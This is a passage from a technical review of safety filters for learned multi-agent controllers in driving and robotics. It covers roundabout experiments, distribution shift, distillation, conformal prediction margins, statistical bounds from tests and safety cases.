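The comparison with human drivers uses drone recordings of a roundabout in Aachen, limited to 112 periods without pedestrians or cyclists. Controlled vehicles replaced all 1,264 human-driven ones, so no controlled car encountered a human driver in the simulation.

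The controlled vehicles had a median travel time of 10.3 seconds, 14% less than the human drivers' 12.0 seconds, and none collided. Of the controlled vehicles, 2.0% stopped before entering the roundabout, compared with 13.8% of the human drivers. Their ride was less comfortable, with about four times as much jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

The controlled vehicles saved time mostly by entering smaller gaps. Human drivers entered about half the time when the circulating car was 3.89 seconds away, while the controlled vehicles did so at 1.39 seconds. The filter has no rule about right of way, so it allows any entry it can certify as safe, even if the circulating car has to brake. In one example, a circulating car slowed from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let another in.

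The same entry could be dangerous if a human were driving the circulating car. At 8.8 m/s, a car 1.39 seconds away is 12.2 m from the point where the paths merge. A driver who takes one second to react covers 8.8 m before braking and then needs 6.5 m to stop at 6 m/s², but only 3.4 m remain. At the human threshold of 3.89 seconds, about 25 m would remain after the driver reacts. The entering car would also be taking the right of way from the circulating car, so it would be at fault under responsibility-sensitive safety.

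Xu and colleagues leave mixed traffic, pedestrians and cyclists to future work. A version for mixed traffic would have to allow for human drivers who don't announce their routes and may not brake, so it would probably wait for larger gaps. About 90% of the time savings came before the merge point, where waiting for larger gaps would add the most delay.

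## Distribution shift between training and deployment

A driving policy trained at a roundabout may later be deployed at an intersection, and a drone trained with two others may join a team of twenty. Such a shift doesn't in itself affect the proven guarantee of a safety filter that stays active during deployment, because the proof doesn't use the policy's training data.

A guarantee depends on data if the filter is an unverified trained network, or if its safety margin comes from recordings of how other agents moved. It depends on data most when engineers remove the filter after training and rely on the policy alone.

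### The same policies on a new map

Xu and colleagues measured how well safety learned from rewards carries over to a new map. For each of three safety rewards, they trained five policies on a roundabout and five on an intersection, then ran every policy on both maps without a filter.

| Safety reward in training | Collisions per km, own map | Collisions per km, unseen map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
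| One-step barrier condition | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Braking to a standstill | 0.05 | 0.59 |

On the unseen map, the policies trained with the braking reward collided once every 1.7 km, about twelve times as often as on the map they were trained on. Testing them only on the training map would have greatly underestimated this rate, although they were still the safest policies on the unseen map.

The one-step reward comes from an earlier paper, *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026), where it gave better task performance at a four-way intersection than two conventional rewards. On the unseen map here, it did worse than the conventional time-to-collision penalty.

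The braking filter of Xu and colleagues protects even these policies on a new map, but the filter needs an accurate map because its constraints include the lane boundaries.

### What a policy fails to learn behind a filter

Action aliasing occurs when a safety filter turns several proposed actions into the same executed action. For example, a velocity-controlled robot is 0.5 m from a wall and its filter has α = 2 per second, so it may approach the wall at no more than 1 m/s. Whether the policy proposes 1, 1.5 or 2 m/s, the robot moves at 1 m/s, reaches the same next state and receives the same reward.

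Soft actor-critic and similar algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the future reward of each proposed action. Here the critic correctly learns that proposing 2 m/s is as good as proposing 1 m/s, because the filter makes them equivalent. Soft actor-critic also rewards variety in the policy's actions, so training pushes the policy to spread its proposals over the whole range. Without the filter, a robot that holds 2 m/s hits the wall after a quarter of a second.

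The filter also keeps certain states out of the training data. For example, if it stops a robot from getting too close to a wall, the data will contain no examples of the robot recovering from that position. Once the filter is removed, a small error can take the robot into a state its policy was never trained on.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) measured the combined effect on a single simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. A policy trained with a filter succeeded in 98.8% of 1,000 random environments with the filter on and in 38.7% with it off. The success rate without a filter was higher, at 51.4%, for a policy that had also been trained without one, using only ordinary rewards and collision penalties.

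### Leaving the filter on

Aliasing does not cause this harm if the filter remains in place during deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that a policy trained with a perfect filter and deployed with the same filter can perform as well as the best safe policy. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest invariant set.

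A perfect filter passes safe actions unchanged, so a policy that proposes only safe actions earns the same reward with or without it. The best reward achievable with the filter is therefore at least as high as that of the best safe policy. It can't be higher, because the robot executes only safe actions whatever the policy proposes, so the two are equal. The theorem also states that training is safe throughout, and that an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of the same kind also converges with the filter.

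Oh and colleagues summarise this as a result about "sufficiently permissive" filters, but the theorem assumes a perfect one. A filter that relies on braking also blocks safe swerves, so the best policy it allows may be slower than the best safe policy. The theorem also assumes that the environment doesn't change. This holds if one algorithm controls the whole team, but when several agents learn separately, each is part of the others' environment and its behaviour keeps changing. The filter still ensures safety in that case if it handles the joint action, but the convergence result no longer applies.

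The experiments used a simulated car on two tasks, with five training runs per method. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and allowed the action only if the car came to a safe stop. This filter prevented all safety violations. Another used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, and allowed some violations, though fewer than training without a filter. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final performance of those trained without one.

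Keeping the filter during deployment is the simplest way to avoid this kind of shift. Engineers may still want to remove it because it needs too much computation, or because it needs the joint state and the robots can't communicate.

### Penalising the filter's corrections

One way to prepare a policy for running without its filter is to make corrections costly. In CBF-RL, the robot executes the corrected action but loses reward for the proposal. One penalty grows with the amount by which the proposal violates the barrier condition. A second equals

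exp(−c²/σ²) − 1,

where c is the size of the correction and σ sets the scale. With σ = 0.5 m/s, a correction of 0.5 m/s costs 0.63 and one of 1 m/s costs 0.98. Near the wall, proposing 2 m/s is now worse than proposing 1.5 m/s, although the robot moves in the same way.

Policies trained with both the filter and these penalties succeeded in 92.7% of environments without the filter and 99.0% with it. Policies trained with the penalties alone succeeded in 91.9%, so most of the gain over 38.7% came from the penalties, and the filter mainly helped by preventing collisions during training. Yang and colleagues also ran policies trained this way on a humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. They don't prove that the unfiltered policy is safe, and a failure rate of 7.3% in simple simulated scenes is high.

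Xu and colleagues used a similar penalty to adapt policies to a map. With the filter on, they trained each of ten unsafe policies further, once on its own map and once on the other. No vehicle collided during any of the 20 training runs. When they tested the policies without the filter, the collision rate had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per km. Further training without a filter, using the time-to-collision reward, lowered it only to 0.59, and the vehicles collided 2.29 times per km during that training.

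The number of vehicles reaching their exits rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the policies did not become safer by keeping vehicles still. With the filter on, it changed 6.1% of the policies' actions, down from 13.7%.

This result is about learning a particular map safely, and isn't evidence that the policies would be as safe on a third map. A rate of 0.04 collisions per km is also still one every 25 km. The comparison also shows that training can be collision-free even when vehicles leave the certified set. With the fixed-horizon backup filter from the earlier comparison, all 20 runs were free of collisions too, but vehicles left the set at some point in 19 of them.

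### Distilling the filter into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues treat the two problems separately. For action aliasing, they replace soft actor-critic with implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value only of actions that the agents executed. The policy then imitates those actions, weighting each in proportion to exp(3A), where A is the action's advantage over the usual outcome in that state. An action with an advantage of 0.5 therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as one with no advantage.

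To cover the missing states, the program builds a set of 256 joint states at every update. It invents 40% of them, placing agents within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or each other and heading towards it. The rest are recorded states, half of them with random changes. In each state, a simple goal-seeking controller proposes a joint action and the filter corrects it. The policy learns to imitate the corrected action, a process called distillation. No agent has to move, so the set can include states just before a crash without causing one.

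Each part was tested in the hardest training setting, in which three agents with acceleration control and local sensing swap places across four obstacles. The same policies were also tested, without retraining, in teams of sixteen agents with two obstacles. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision and the share of agents that reached their goals, all without a filter.

| Training method | Collisions, 3 agents | Goals, 3 agents | Collisions, 16 agents | Goals, 16 agents |
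|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Soft actor-critic and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

Avoiding aliasing cut collisions from 98.3% to 8.0% with three agents but made no difference in the larger team. Distillation accounted for most of the safety improvement. With distillation, even soft actor-critic had no collisions in the training setting, and the policy that only imitated the filter was the safest with sixteen agents. Learning from reward mainly helped more agents reach their goals.

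With local sensing, the full method had no collisions in any of the six combinations that Gadipudi and colleagues tested. These paired velocity or acceleration control with one agent and four obstacles, three agents and two obstacles, or three agents and four obstacles. Each combination had 300 episodes, for a total of 1,800.

Gadipudi and colleagues also trained their teams with a multi-agent version of CBF-RL. With local sensing, single agents had very few or no collisions, but teams of three with acceleration control collided in 22.7% of episodes with two obstacles and 44.0% with four. With four obstacles, few agents reached their goals even with the filter on. Gadipudi and colleagues suggest that the reward punishes any approach to an obstacle or neighbour, which every route through a crowded crossing involves. They chose the reward's penalty weight from three values with one training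 run each, so better tuning might narrow the difference.

### From training loss to collision probability

Gadipudi and colleagues claim that the distillation loss certifies the safety of the unfiltered policy. Their proof for velocity-controlled agents links the loss to the collision probability in four steps.

1. The loss L measures how far the policy's actions are from the filter's. If n agents have a top speed of u_max, the mean squared distance e² between their joint action and the filter's is at most n·u_max²·L.
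2. An action that is close to a safe one can violate the barrier condition only slightly. The violation ν is at most e for an obstacle or wall and √2·e for a pair of agents.
3. By the d/α bound from the section on model errors, with ν in place of d, violations that never exceed ν let the barrier function fall to −ν/α at worst. A collision needs it to fall below −ρ, where ρ is the safety margin.
4. If the mean square of ν is small, large violations must be rare. This gives, for each constraint and each time step,

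probability of a collision ≤ C × (mean of ν²)/(αρ)².

The mean in the last step is over the states used for distillation, but the agents collide in the states they meet in deployment. The coverage assumption connects the two by requiring that any kind of state turn up at most C times as often in deployment as in distillation.

The resulting bound is uninformative when calculated from the published figures for one policy, trained with five agents and four obstacles. The loss was 0.012 and the top speed 2 m/s, so a typical e is 2 × √(5 × 0.012), or 0.49 m/s. With α = 3 per second and an obstacle margin ρ of 0.075 m, αρ is 0.225 m/s. Even with C = 1, the bound is (0.49/0.225)², or about 4.7, and no probability can exceed 1.

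The bound is tighter when it is computed from directly measured violations instead of from the loss. The typical violation on the distillation states was 0.05 m/s, which gives a bound of about 5% per step. But the bound for a whole run is the sum over its steps, and the agents take 20 steps per second, so it passes 100% after about a second. To bring it below 1% for one obstacle over a full episode of 1,000 steps, the violations would have to be about 70 times smaller. In the test, 0.7% of episodes contained a collision.

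The theorem is correct, and its inequalities held in all the tests that Gadipudi and colleagues ran on 75 trained policies. At these loss values, however, the theorem doesn't certify anything useful. The loss is better suited to comparing policies. Across the 21 velocity-controlled policies, its rank correlation with the collision rate was 0.86, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

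### Can the coverage assumption hold?

The assumption fails if deployment includes any kind of state that distillation leaves out. Suppose the synthetic states never place a robot between two others that are half a metre apart, but this happens once in a million steps in a warehouse. The synthetic probability is zero, and multiplying it by C still gives zero, so no value of C works.

The proof also holds under a weaker condition, that the mean of ν² in deployment is at most C times its mean on the distillation states. Gadipudi and colleagues measured the ratio of these two means. In the training scenes, it was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls under velocity control, because the synthetic distillation states are more dangerous than most states the agents meet. For pairs of agents, it reached 8.

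Measuring the ratio requires running the policy without its filter in its deployment environment, which a safety proof was supposed to make possible. A hundred episodes can also miss the rare states that matter most. The ratio holds only for the scenes where it was measured. When the policy trained with five agents and four obstacles ran in teams of sixteen with two obstacles, its typical violation grew from 0.05 to 0.17 m/s, increasing the mean square about twelvefold. The share of episodes with a collision rose from 0.7% to 16.3%.

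The filter's correction to prevent a collision between two agents depends on what both propose. An agent with local sensing doesn't know its neighbour's proposal, so it can't imitate the filter exactly, however long it trains. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that the two agents still never collide if, at every step, each violates its own half of the pair's constraint by less than αρ/2. This limit is 0.3 m/s for their pair margin of 0.2 m, and it applies to teams of any size. Only tests can show how often agents in a larger crowd stay within it.

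Gadipudi and colleagues rely on measurement for agents that control acceleration, including in most of their results on team size and in all their flights.

### Larger teams and real drones

The policies trained with three acceleration-controlled agents had no collisions in teams of up to eight. With random starting points and goals, fewer than 1% of episodes contained a collision in teams of up to sixteen, and 3.3% did in teams of twenty, while over 99% of agents reached their goals. In a harder layout, where all agents start on a circle and each must reach the opposite side, collisions occurred only in teams of more than twelve.

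Each agent observes only what is within 3 m and processes its neighbours with an attention network that accepts any number of them. In a larger team, an agent therefore receives inputs similar to those in training until the space around it becomes more crowded than it was in training. This probably explains why the random layouts, which spread the agents out, were easier.

Good results in the training setting don't predict how well a policy will transfer. Gadipudi and colleagues trained four policies, each with a different weight on distillation relative to reward. In the training setting, which had three agents, none of the four collided, and the policy with the lowest weight reached the most goals. In teams of sixteen, collision rates ranged from 1.3% with the highest weight to 36% with the lowest. Testing only with three agents would therefore have favored the policy that collided most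 in larger teams.

Gadipudi and colleagues then flew the policies without a filter on teams of three and five Crazyflie drones. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. In the other flight, two drones touched in a narrow opening between obstacles. Both had followed their commands accurately, so the policy's commands had caused the contact.

The obstacles were stacks of buckets with a radius of 0.16 m, represented in the policy's input as discs with a radius of 0.30 m. In four flights, a drone entered one of these discs. The simulator would have counted that as a collision, but the extra margin kept the propellers at least 3 cm from the buckets. Motion-capture cameras supplied accurate positions, and a computer on the ground filtered out everything beyond each drone's sensing radius. The flights therefore test the shift from simulated to real motion, but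 not from perfect to real sensors.

### Margins calibrated on recorded paths

A filter that stays active during deployment still depends on data if it has to predict other agents. Conformal prediction replaces the impractical worst-case bounds of the previous section with a margin calculated from recordings of those agents' behavior.

Suppose a robot's program predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Engineers measure its error on each of 99 recorded paths that they didn't use to train it, and take the 95th smallest error as a radius r. The filter then treats a disc of radius r around each new prediction as occupied.

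If the new path comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the 95 smallest with a probability of at least 95%, and in that case the pedestrian is inside the disc. In general, with n recorded paths and a permitted failure rate δ, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

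If k is larger than n, there aren't enough recordings. A failure rate of 5% needs at least 19.

The argument doesn't require the prediction program to be good, since a bad one only produces a larger disc. It also doesn't require the errors to follow a Gaussian distribution, an assumption that was the weak point in Cheng and colleagues' method. For example, if a pedestrian may pass on either side, a prediction in the middle produces a disc wide enough to cover both sides.

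The guarantee covers only one prediction. If the car needs 2.4 seconds to stop and makes a prediction for each tenth of a second, there are 24 chances of an error. Allowing each prediction a failure rate of 5%/24 keeps the total chance of an error to at most 5%, but requires at least 479 recordings. Scoring each path by its largest error over all 24 moments needs fewer recordings and gives one disc size that covers the whole path with 95% probability.

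The 95% is also an average over all pedestrians, so the guarantee can still be true if 4% of them are running children and the disc is too small for every one of those children.

### When the other agents react

The ranking argument assumes that the recorded paths and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds when all the paths are drawn independently from the same distribution, but not when the recordings come from a quiet morning and the new path from the end of the school day.

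A robot's own behaviour can also break the assumption. Suppose engineers record pedestrians around a robot that passes everyone at 2 m. Nobody reacts to it, so the predictions are accurate and r is 0.3 m. With a disc of that radius, the filter can let the robot pass at 0.5 m. Pedestrians now step aside or stop, so their paths differ from the recordings and 0.3 m may be too small.

Recalibrating on newly recorded paths doesn't eliminate the distribution shift, because the new radius changes the robot's behaviour, which changes the paths again. In multi-agent learning, every update to one agent's policy can cause the same kind of shift for the predictions of all the others.

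Several repairs limit how much the paths may change. If the robot's new behaviour affects at most 3% of paths, a 95% guarantee drops to 92%, and engineers can calibrate at 98% to keep 95%. The coverage assumption of Gadipudi and colleagues would also work here. If no kind of path becomes more than C times as frequent, the failure rate rises from δ to at most Cδ.

Another repair limits how far each update can move the paths. Suppose changing the robot's path by 1 m shifts a pedestrian's path by at most 0.2 m. If an update changes the robot's path by no more than 0.5 m, the pedestrian's path shifts by at most 0.1 m, so a radius of 0.4 m is enough as long as the predictions stay the same. The engineers can then deploy the update, record new paths, recalibrate and make the next small change. Each round keeps its guarantee only if the 0.2 m figure is a true bound on how people react, which recordings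 alone can't prove.

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no such bound. It adjusts the failure rate used for the radius after every prediction:

new rate = old rate + γ·(δ − miss),

where miss is 1 if the pedestrian was outside the disc and 0 otherwise. With δ = 5% and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers the rate by 0.019 and enlarges the disc, and each success raises the rate by 0.001. The two balance when one prediction in twenty fails, so the long-run failure rate approaches 5% however the pedestrians behave, even if they react to the robot.

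This holds only on average over a long run, so the failures may all occur in the busiest minutes, when they are most dangerous. The disc also grows only after a miss, and it can grow suddenly. A robot that was a safe distance from the old disc may then be inside the new one, with no action that satisfies its filter. To keep recursive feasibility, the filter needs a backup manoeuvre that remains safe when the disc grows.

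## What test results can establish, and how they are combined with proofs

Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to bound the next error. A similar calculation uses a series of collision-free tests to bound the collision rate.

### The bound from tests without a failure

Suppose every test fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, this chance is small, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. Setting the chance to 5% gives the upper bound on p at 95% confidence:

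p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (about 2.996), rounded. The 95% describes the method, not the particular system. If the true failure rate is above the bound, the chance that all n tests succeed is less than 5%.

The table applies this to results from earlier sections. The last row includes one failure in 18 flights, so the table gives an interval for the failure rate. If the true rate were below the interval, the chance of one or more failures in 18 flights would be less than 2.5%. If it were above the interval, the chance of at most one failure would also be less than 2.5%.

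| Test | Failures | Failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled policies, all six settings | 0 in 1,800 episodes | Below 0.17% |
| Distilled policies, one setting | 0 in 300 episodes | Below 1.0% |
| One filter for connected vehicles | 0 in 60 runs | Below 4.9% |
| Drone flights without a filter | 1 in 18 flights | 0.1% to 27% |

The 1,800 episodes of Gadipudi and colleagues are split equally among six settings, so the first bound limits only the average collision rate across the six. If one setting had a true collision rate of 1% and the other five had a rate of zero, the average would be 0.17%, and there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in all 1,800 episodes. For a claim about one setting, only its own 300 episodes count.

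The drone flights also mix different layouts. Six flights through scattered obstacles had no contact, which only shows that the failure rate there is below 39%. Two drones touched in the only flight through a tight row of obstacles, and one failure in one flight is compatible with any failure rate from 2.5% to 100%. The distances are more informative than the counts. In the 17 flights without contact, the closest that any two drones came was 18 cm between centres, and propellers touch when the centres are 13 cm apart.

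### Sixty runs and the certified set

In the filter comparison by Xu and colleagues, six filters had no collisions in 60 runs each, so all six have the same upper bound of 4.9% on their collision rate, even though two left the certified set in some runs. A filter that collides once in 1,000 runs has a 94% chance of having no collisions in 60 runs. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a collision, or 50 hours of simulated traffic, for each filter.

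Exits from the certified set are more common than collisions, so counting them gives more information. Fourteen exits in 60 runs put the exit rate between about 13% and 36%, and four exits put it between 2% and 16%. The new filter had no exits, but this is only weak evidence that its exit rate is lower than that of the filter with four. If both filters had the same exit rate and there were four exits in total, all four would come from the other filter about 6% of the time.

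The theorem does separate them. A single exit from the certified set refutes the claim that a filter always keeps the system inside it, but no number of runs without an exit can prove that claim. For the new filter, as for shields, such runs are mainly a check on the software. For example, the program accepts violations of up to 0.4 mm, and the resulting error of at most 8 mm has to fit within the required clearances. Running the software 60 times might reveal a programming mistake in such a detail, which the theorem can't detect.

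Gadipudi and colleagues used tests in the same way. They evaluated the proof's inequality relating imitation error to constraint violation 68 million times and found no exceptions. They also checked 724 collisions of velocity-controlled agents, and each came after a build-up of violations as large as the theorem requires.

### How far a vehicle would have to drive

Xu and colleagues replayed recorded roundabout traffic in which 1,264 vehicles drove a total of 115 km in 4.4 vehicle-hours. With no collisions in 115 km, the collision rate is below one per 38 km at 95% confidence. If each of the ten policies they used drove the whole recording, the total is about 1,150 km and the bound is one collision per 380 km. This second bound holds only if ten replays of the same traffic count as independent.

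The crash rate of human drivers is far below either bound. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, when vehicles covered about 3.2 trillion miles, or about one crash per 870,000 km. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, a controlled fleet would need to drive about 2.6 million km without a crash. At the average speed in the recordings, that would take one vehicle about eleven years of driving.

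The comparison is rough because police reports omit most minor bumps, while the simulator counts every contact with another vehicle or a lane boundary. A kilometre of roundabout also has more conflicts than an average kilometre of road.

Because traffic deaths are rare, it takes a lot of driving to measure their rate. Human drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2016, when Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher. For 95% confidence, they would need 275 million miles without a fatality. Every major change to the software would restart the count. This problem is worse in multi-agent learning, because each training update produces a new policy.

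### Runs that are not independent

The formula assumes that tests are independent, but simulated runs often share a policy, a map or a random seed. The 60 runs per filter came from ten policies, six runs each. If a policy tends to produce dangerous behavior, that behavior probably appears in several of its runs, so six runs with one policy provide less evidence than one run with each of six policies.

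A common approximation divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per policy and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike those runs are. With ρ = 0.5, the 60 runs are worth about 17 independent ones and the bound rises from 4.9% to 16%. With ρ = 1, they are worth ten and the bound is 26%.

The right sample size, n, also depends on the question. Gadipudi and colleagues trained three policies for each setting, with a different random seed for each. The 300 episodes can be used to estimate how often those three policies collide. But someone training a fourth policy by the same method needs to know how often training produces an unsafe one, and for that n is 3. If all three policies are good, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of bad ones is below 63%. Likewise, good results on two maps show only that the rate of bad maps is below 78%.

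Reusing seeds for the simulated traffic has a similar effect. If every policy is tested on the same three random traffic patterns, the tests will miss any difficult arrangement of cars that doesn't occur in those patterns.

Choosing among results can also bias a bound. If an engineer saves 20 versions of a policy during training, tests them all and reports the one without collisions, the absence of collisions may be partly luck. Gadipudi and colleagues avoided this bias by always reporting the final version. When a choice is unavoidable, the bound can be computed from a new set of tests on the chosen policy.

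### Simulators that share the filter's model

Tests in a simulator that uses the filter's own equations of motion can't reveal errors in those equations. The corridor robots from the section on model errors have brakes that deliver 1.6 m/s² instead of 2. In a simulator that assumes 2 m/s², the filter would pass a million head-on approaches without a collision, and the formula would correctly put the simulated robots' collision rate below three in a million. But the real robots would collide every time they approached each other at full speed.

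*The Robotarium* (Wilson and Egerstedt) notes that simulations often neglect wheel slip, motor behaviour, computing time, communication delays and sensor noise. The proofs in earlier sections also assume that most of these effects are absent. A filter and its simulator therefore tend to omit the same effects, so a simulation without safety violations adds little evidence where the proof is weakest.

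Even a test based on recorded traffic can contain such assumptions. Xu and colleagues used recordings that don't include the vehicles' braking limits, so they assumed 6 m/s² for every car and 5 m/s² for every van. The simulated vehicles then braked at exactly those rates.

Physical tests include the neglected effects but are expensive, so there are few of them. In the drone flights, each drone stayed within 2.4 cm of its commanded position 95% of the time, but the drones moved at half the speed of a scaled copy of the simulation. The flights are therefore good evidence about tracking at that speed and weaker evidence about tracking in faster flight.

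### The risk grows with the team

Suppose each pair of agents has a 0.1% chance of colliding during a mission. With two agents, that is the risk for the whole mission. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and if the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one collision is

1 − 0.999¹⁹⁰ = 17%.

With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs, and a collision is almost certain if the pairs are independent. If they aren't, the risk for twenty agents can be lower or slightly higher than under independence, but it can't exceed 19% (190 pairs × 0.1% per pair).

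To keep the collision risk for the whole team of twenty at 0.1%, the risk for each pair must be about one in 190,000. Showing this for a single pair would take about 570,000 tests without a collision.

Testing pairs alone isn't enough, because other agents nearby can make a pair more dangerous, as in the leaky corners described earlier. In Gadipudi and colleagues' random layouts with sixteen agents, which form 120 pairs, fewer than 1% of episodes contained a collision. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so if only the number of pairs mattered, at most about 1.6% of episodes would have contained a collision, but 3.3% did. Crowding may explain the difference, but with only 300 episodes, the true rate could be between 1.6% and 6%, so the difference could also be due to chance.

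### Looking for failures on purpose

Random tests mostly cover easy situations, so stress tests deliberately create hard ones. Examples include the unsafe policies in the filter comparison and the circle layout in the distillation experiments.

A search can look for the worst case directly. The acceleration-controlled agents of Gadipudi and colleagues had no collisions in 900 of the local-sensing episodes, and their filter had a margin of 10 cm around obstacles. In a separate simulation, an adversarial approach on a tangent to the obstacle used up 8 to 10 cm of this margin because of the time between control steps, while approaches straight towards the obstacle used none. The collision-free episodes did not show how little margin was left in the tangential case.

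A stress test shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen in use. Importance sampling estimates the frequency by running dangerous situations more often than they occur in use and giving each result less weight. If a situation is 10,000 times as common in the tests as in use, each failure in that situation counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

Suppose one drive in 10,000 includes a car that cuts in sharply, and the filter fails in 2% of these cases. The overall failure rate is then two per million drives, so ordinary random testing would produce one failure every 500,000 drives on average. With importance sampling, an engineer simulates 1,000 sharp cut-ins and sees about 20 failures. This puts the overall rate between about 1.2 and 3.1 per million drives at 95% confidence, provided that sharp cut-ins are the only cause of failure and happen once in 10,000 drives.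 If they happen ten times as often, the estimate is ten times too low.

Splitting divides a rare failure into more common stages. Suppose two robots come within 2 m of each other in 1% of runs, come within 1 m in 2% of those runs, and collide in 5% of the runs where they come within 1 m. Multiplying these rates gives one collision in 100,000 runs. The simulator saves the states at each stage and starts many new runs from them, so a few thousand runs can estimate a probability that would otherwise take hundreds of thousands.

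Both methods produce far more precise estimates from the same computing time, but the estimates still apply only to the simulator. For a filter with a proof, stress tests are most useful when they deliberately violate one of the proof's assumptions. Engineers can gradually weaken the simulated brakes, delay messages or hide obstacles, and record the conditions under which the first collision occurs. If the corridor filter starts to fail when braking deceleration drops to 1.9 m/s², the brakes need much better maintenance than if it starts to fail at 1.2 m/s².

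### Long runs on real robots

The Robotarium at the Georgia Institute of Technology has some of the longest records of a safety filter running on physical robots. Its barrier-function filter protects robots that run remote users' programs. These programs are an unplanned stress test, because the users didn't design them to suit the filter.

Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021), in *The Robotarium*, report that 0.76% of 3,402 remotely submitted experiments over a year of autonomous operation failed and needed a person to recover them. That is about 26 experiments, which puts the underlying rate between 0.5% and 1.1%. This is a failure rate for the whole laboratory rather than a collision rate, since a flat battery or a software crash would also count.

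In *GTernal*, Kim, Davis and colleagues describe ten small wheeled robots that ran 453 experiments in three days. People had to intervene six times, each time because a robot had failed to charge. Building work had disturbed the cameras that track the robots' positions, so the robots missed their charging stations.

A collision would also have required a person to intervene, so this record implies that no experiment ended in a collision. If the experiments were independent, the rate of such collisions is below 0.7% per experiment. They weren't fully independent, because the same ten robots ran all of them and 242 of the 453 repeated two standard programs. Counting only the 211 experiments that users submitted raises the bound to 1.4%. The robots reach only about 26 cm/s, so the record is weak evidence about fast vehicles that need a long distance to brake.

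The record provides limited evidence about the filter itself for two reasons. The filter is off while a robot drives the last stretch to its charger, because the stations are close together and the filter would push the robots off course. The filter also relies on the central cameras that the building work disturbed, so a camera error can give the robot's controller and its filter wrong information at the same time.

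To reduce this dependence, Kim, Davis and colleagues added a second filter that runs on each robot and uses seven distance sensors. In one demonstration, four robots crossed the arena and avoided three obstacles that the cameras couldn't detect. In another, three robots started on a circle and each crossed to the opposite side without colliding. These are single demonstrations. Each sensor also covers only 25 degrees, so the seven together cover at most 175 of the 360 degrees around the robot.

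The laboratory's engineers also changed the filter's mathematics. *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (2019) explains that the barrier functions did not yet account for disturbances such as wheel slip and lost data packets. It adds an allowance for them, as the robust conditions described earlier do.

### Adding up the evidence in a safety case

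Garg and colleagues name the transfer of theoretical guarantees to practice as an open problem. Engineers in other safety-critical industries handle it with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For a filter with a proof, the argument can start from the theorem. If the theorem says that no collision happens while assumptions A₁ to A_k all hold, then every collision requires at least one of them to fail, so

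P(collision) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + … + P(A_k fails).

This moves the testing from collisions to assumptions. The next table shows how it might look for the corridor robots.

| Assumption | Evidence before use | Check during use | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes deliver at least 1.6 m/s² | Tests with worn brakes on a wet floor | Compare the speed lost in braking with the model | Lower the speed limit or withdraw the robot |
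| Messages are at most 0.1 s old | Tests of the network under full load | Read the time stamps | Widen the gap, then stop |
| The filter answers within each control period | Timing on the robot's own computer | Run a timer | Brake |
| Sensors detect every object in range | Trials with many kinds of object | Log objects found in space reported free | Slow down and review the detector |

Adding the failure bounds for a proof's assumptions can give a larger bound than testing the complete system directly. Suppose a proof has five assumptions and each passes 10,000 tests without a failure. To be 95% confident in all five bounds together, engineers can use 99% confidence for each, which gives a failure rate below 0.046% per assumption and a total below 0.23%. Ten thousand collision-free runs of the complete system would give a bound of 0.03% at the same 95% confidence.

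Assumptions can be faster to test than the complete system. A brake test takes seconds, while a run of the complete system may take an hour. Some assumptions also rest on a physical limit and don't need statistical evidence. Most importantly, when a training update changes the policy, direct tests of the complete system have to start again, but the brake tests remain valid because the theorem holds for every policy.

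Some assumptions, such as the assumption that a filter always finishes within the control period, have little evidence. Xu and colleagues timed their filter over 500 steps for each number of vehicles. With 18 or more vehicles, 95% of the steps took less than 14 ms, far below the control period of 100 ms. But even if none of the 500 steps took longer than 100 ms, the rate of late steps could be as high as 0.6%, or one every 17 seconds at ten steps per second. Xu and colleagues also used a laptop processor, which may be faster than the computer in a car.

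A monitor reduces the risk further only if it doesn't tend to fail at the same time as the system it monitors. If the brakes are too weak on 0.1% of missions and the monitor independently fails on 1%, both fail on 0.001% of missions. That rate can rise to nearly 0.1% when the same wet floor weakens the brakes and makes the monitor's speed sensor inaccurate.

Three standards describe parts of this approach:

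- ASTM F3269 covers run-time assurance for aircraft. A complex function that nobody can fully verify, such as a learned policy, works alongside a simpler monitor and a recovery function, and a switch hands over control when the monitor detects danger. The strictest verification then applies to the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, as it does to a safety filter and its backup manoeuvre.
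- UL 4600 covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe a number of test kilometres. Developers must also track indicators during operation that would show a claim to be false.
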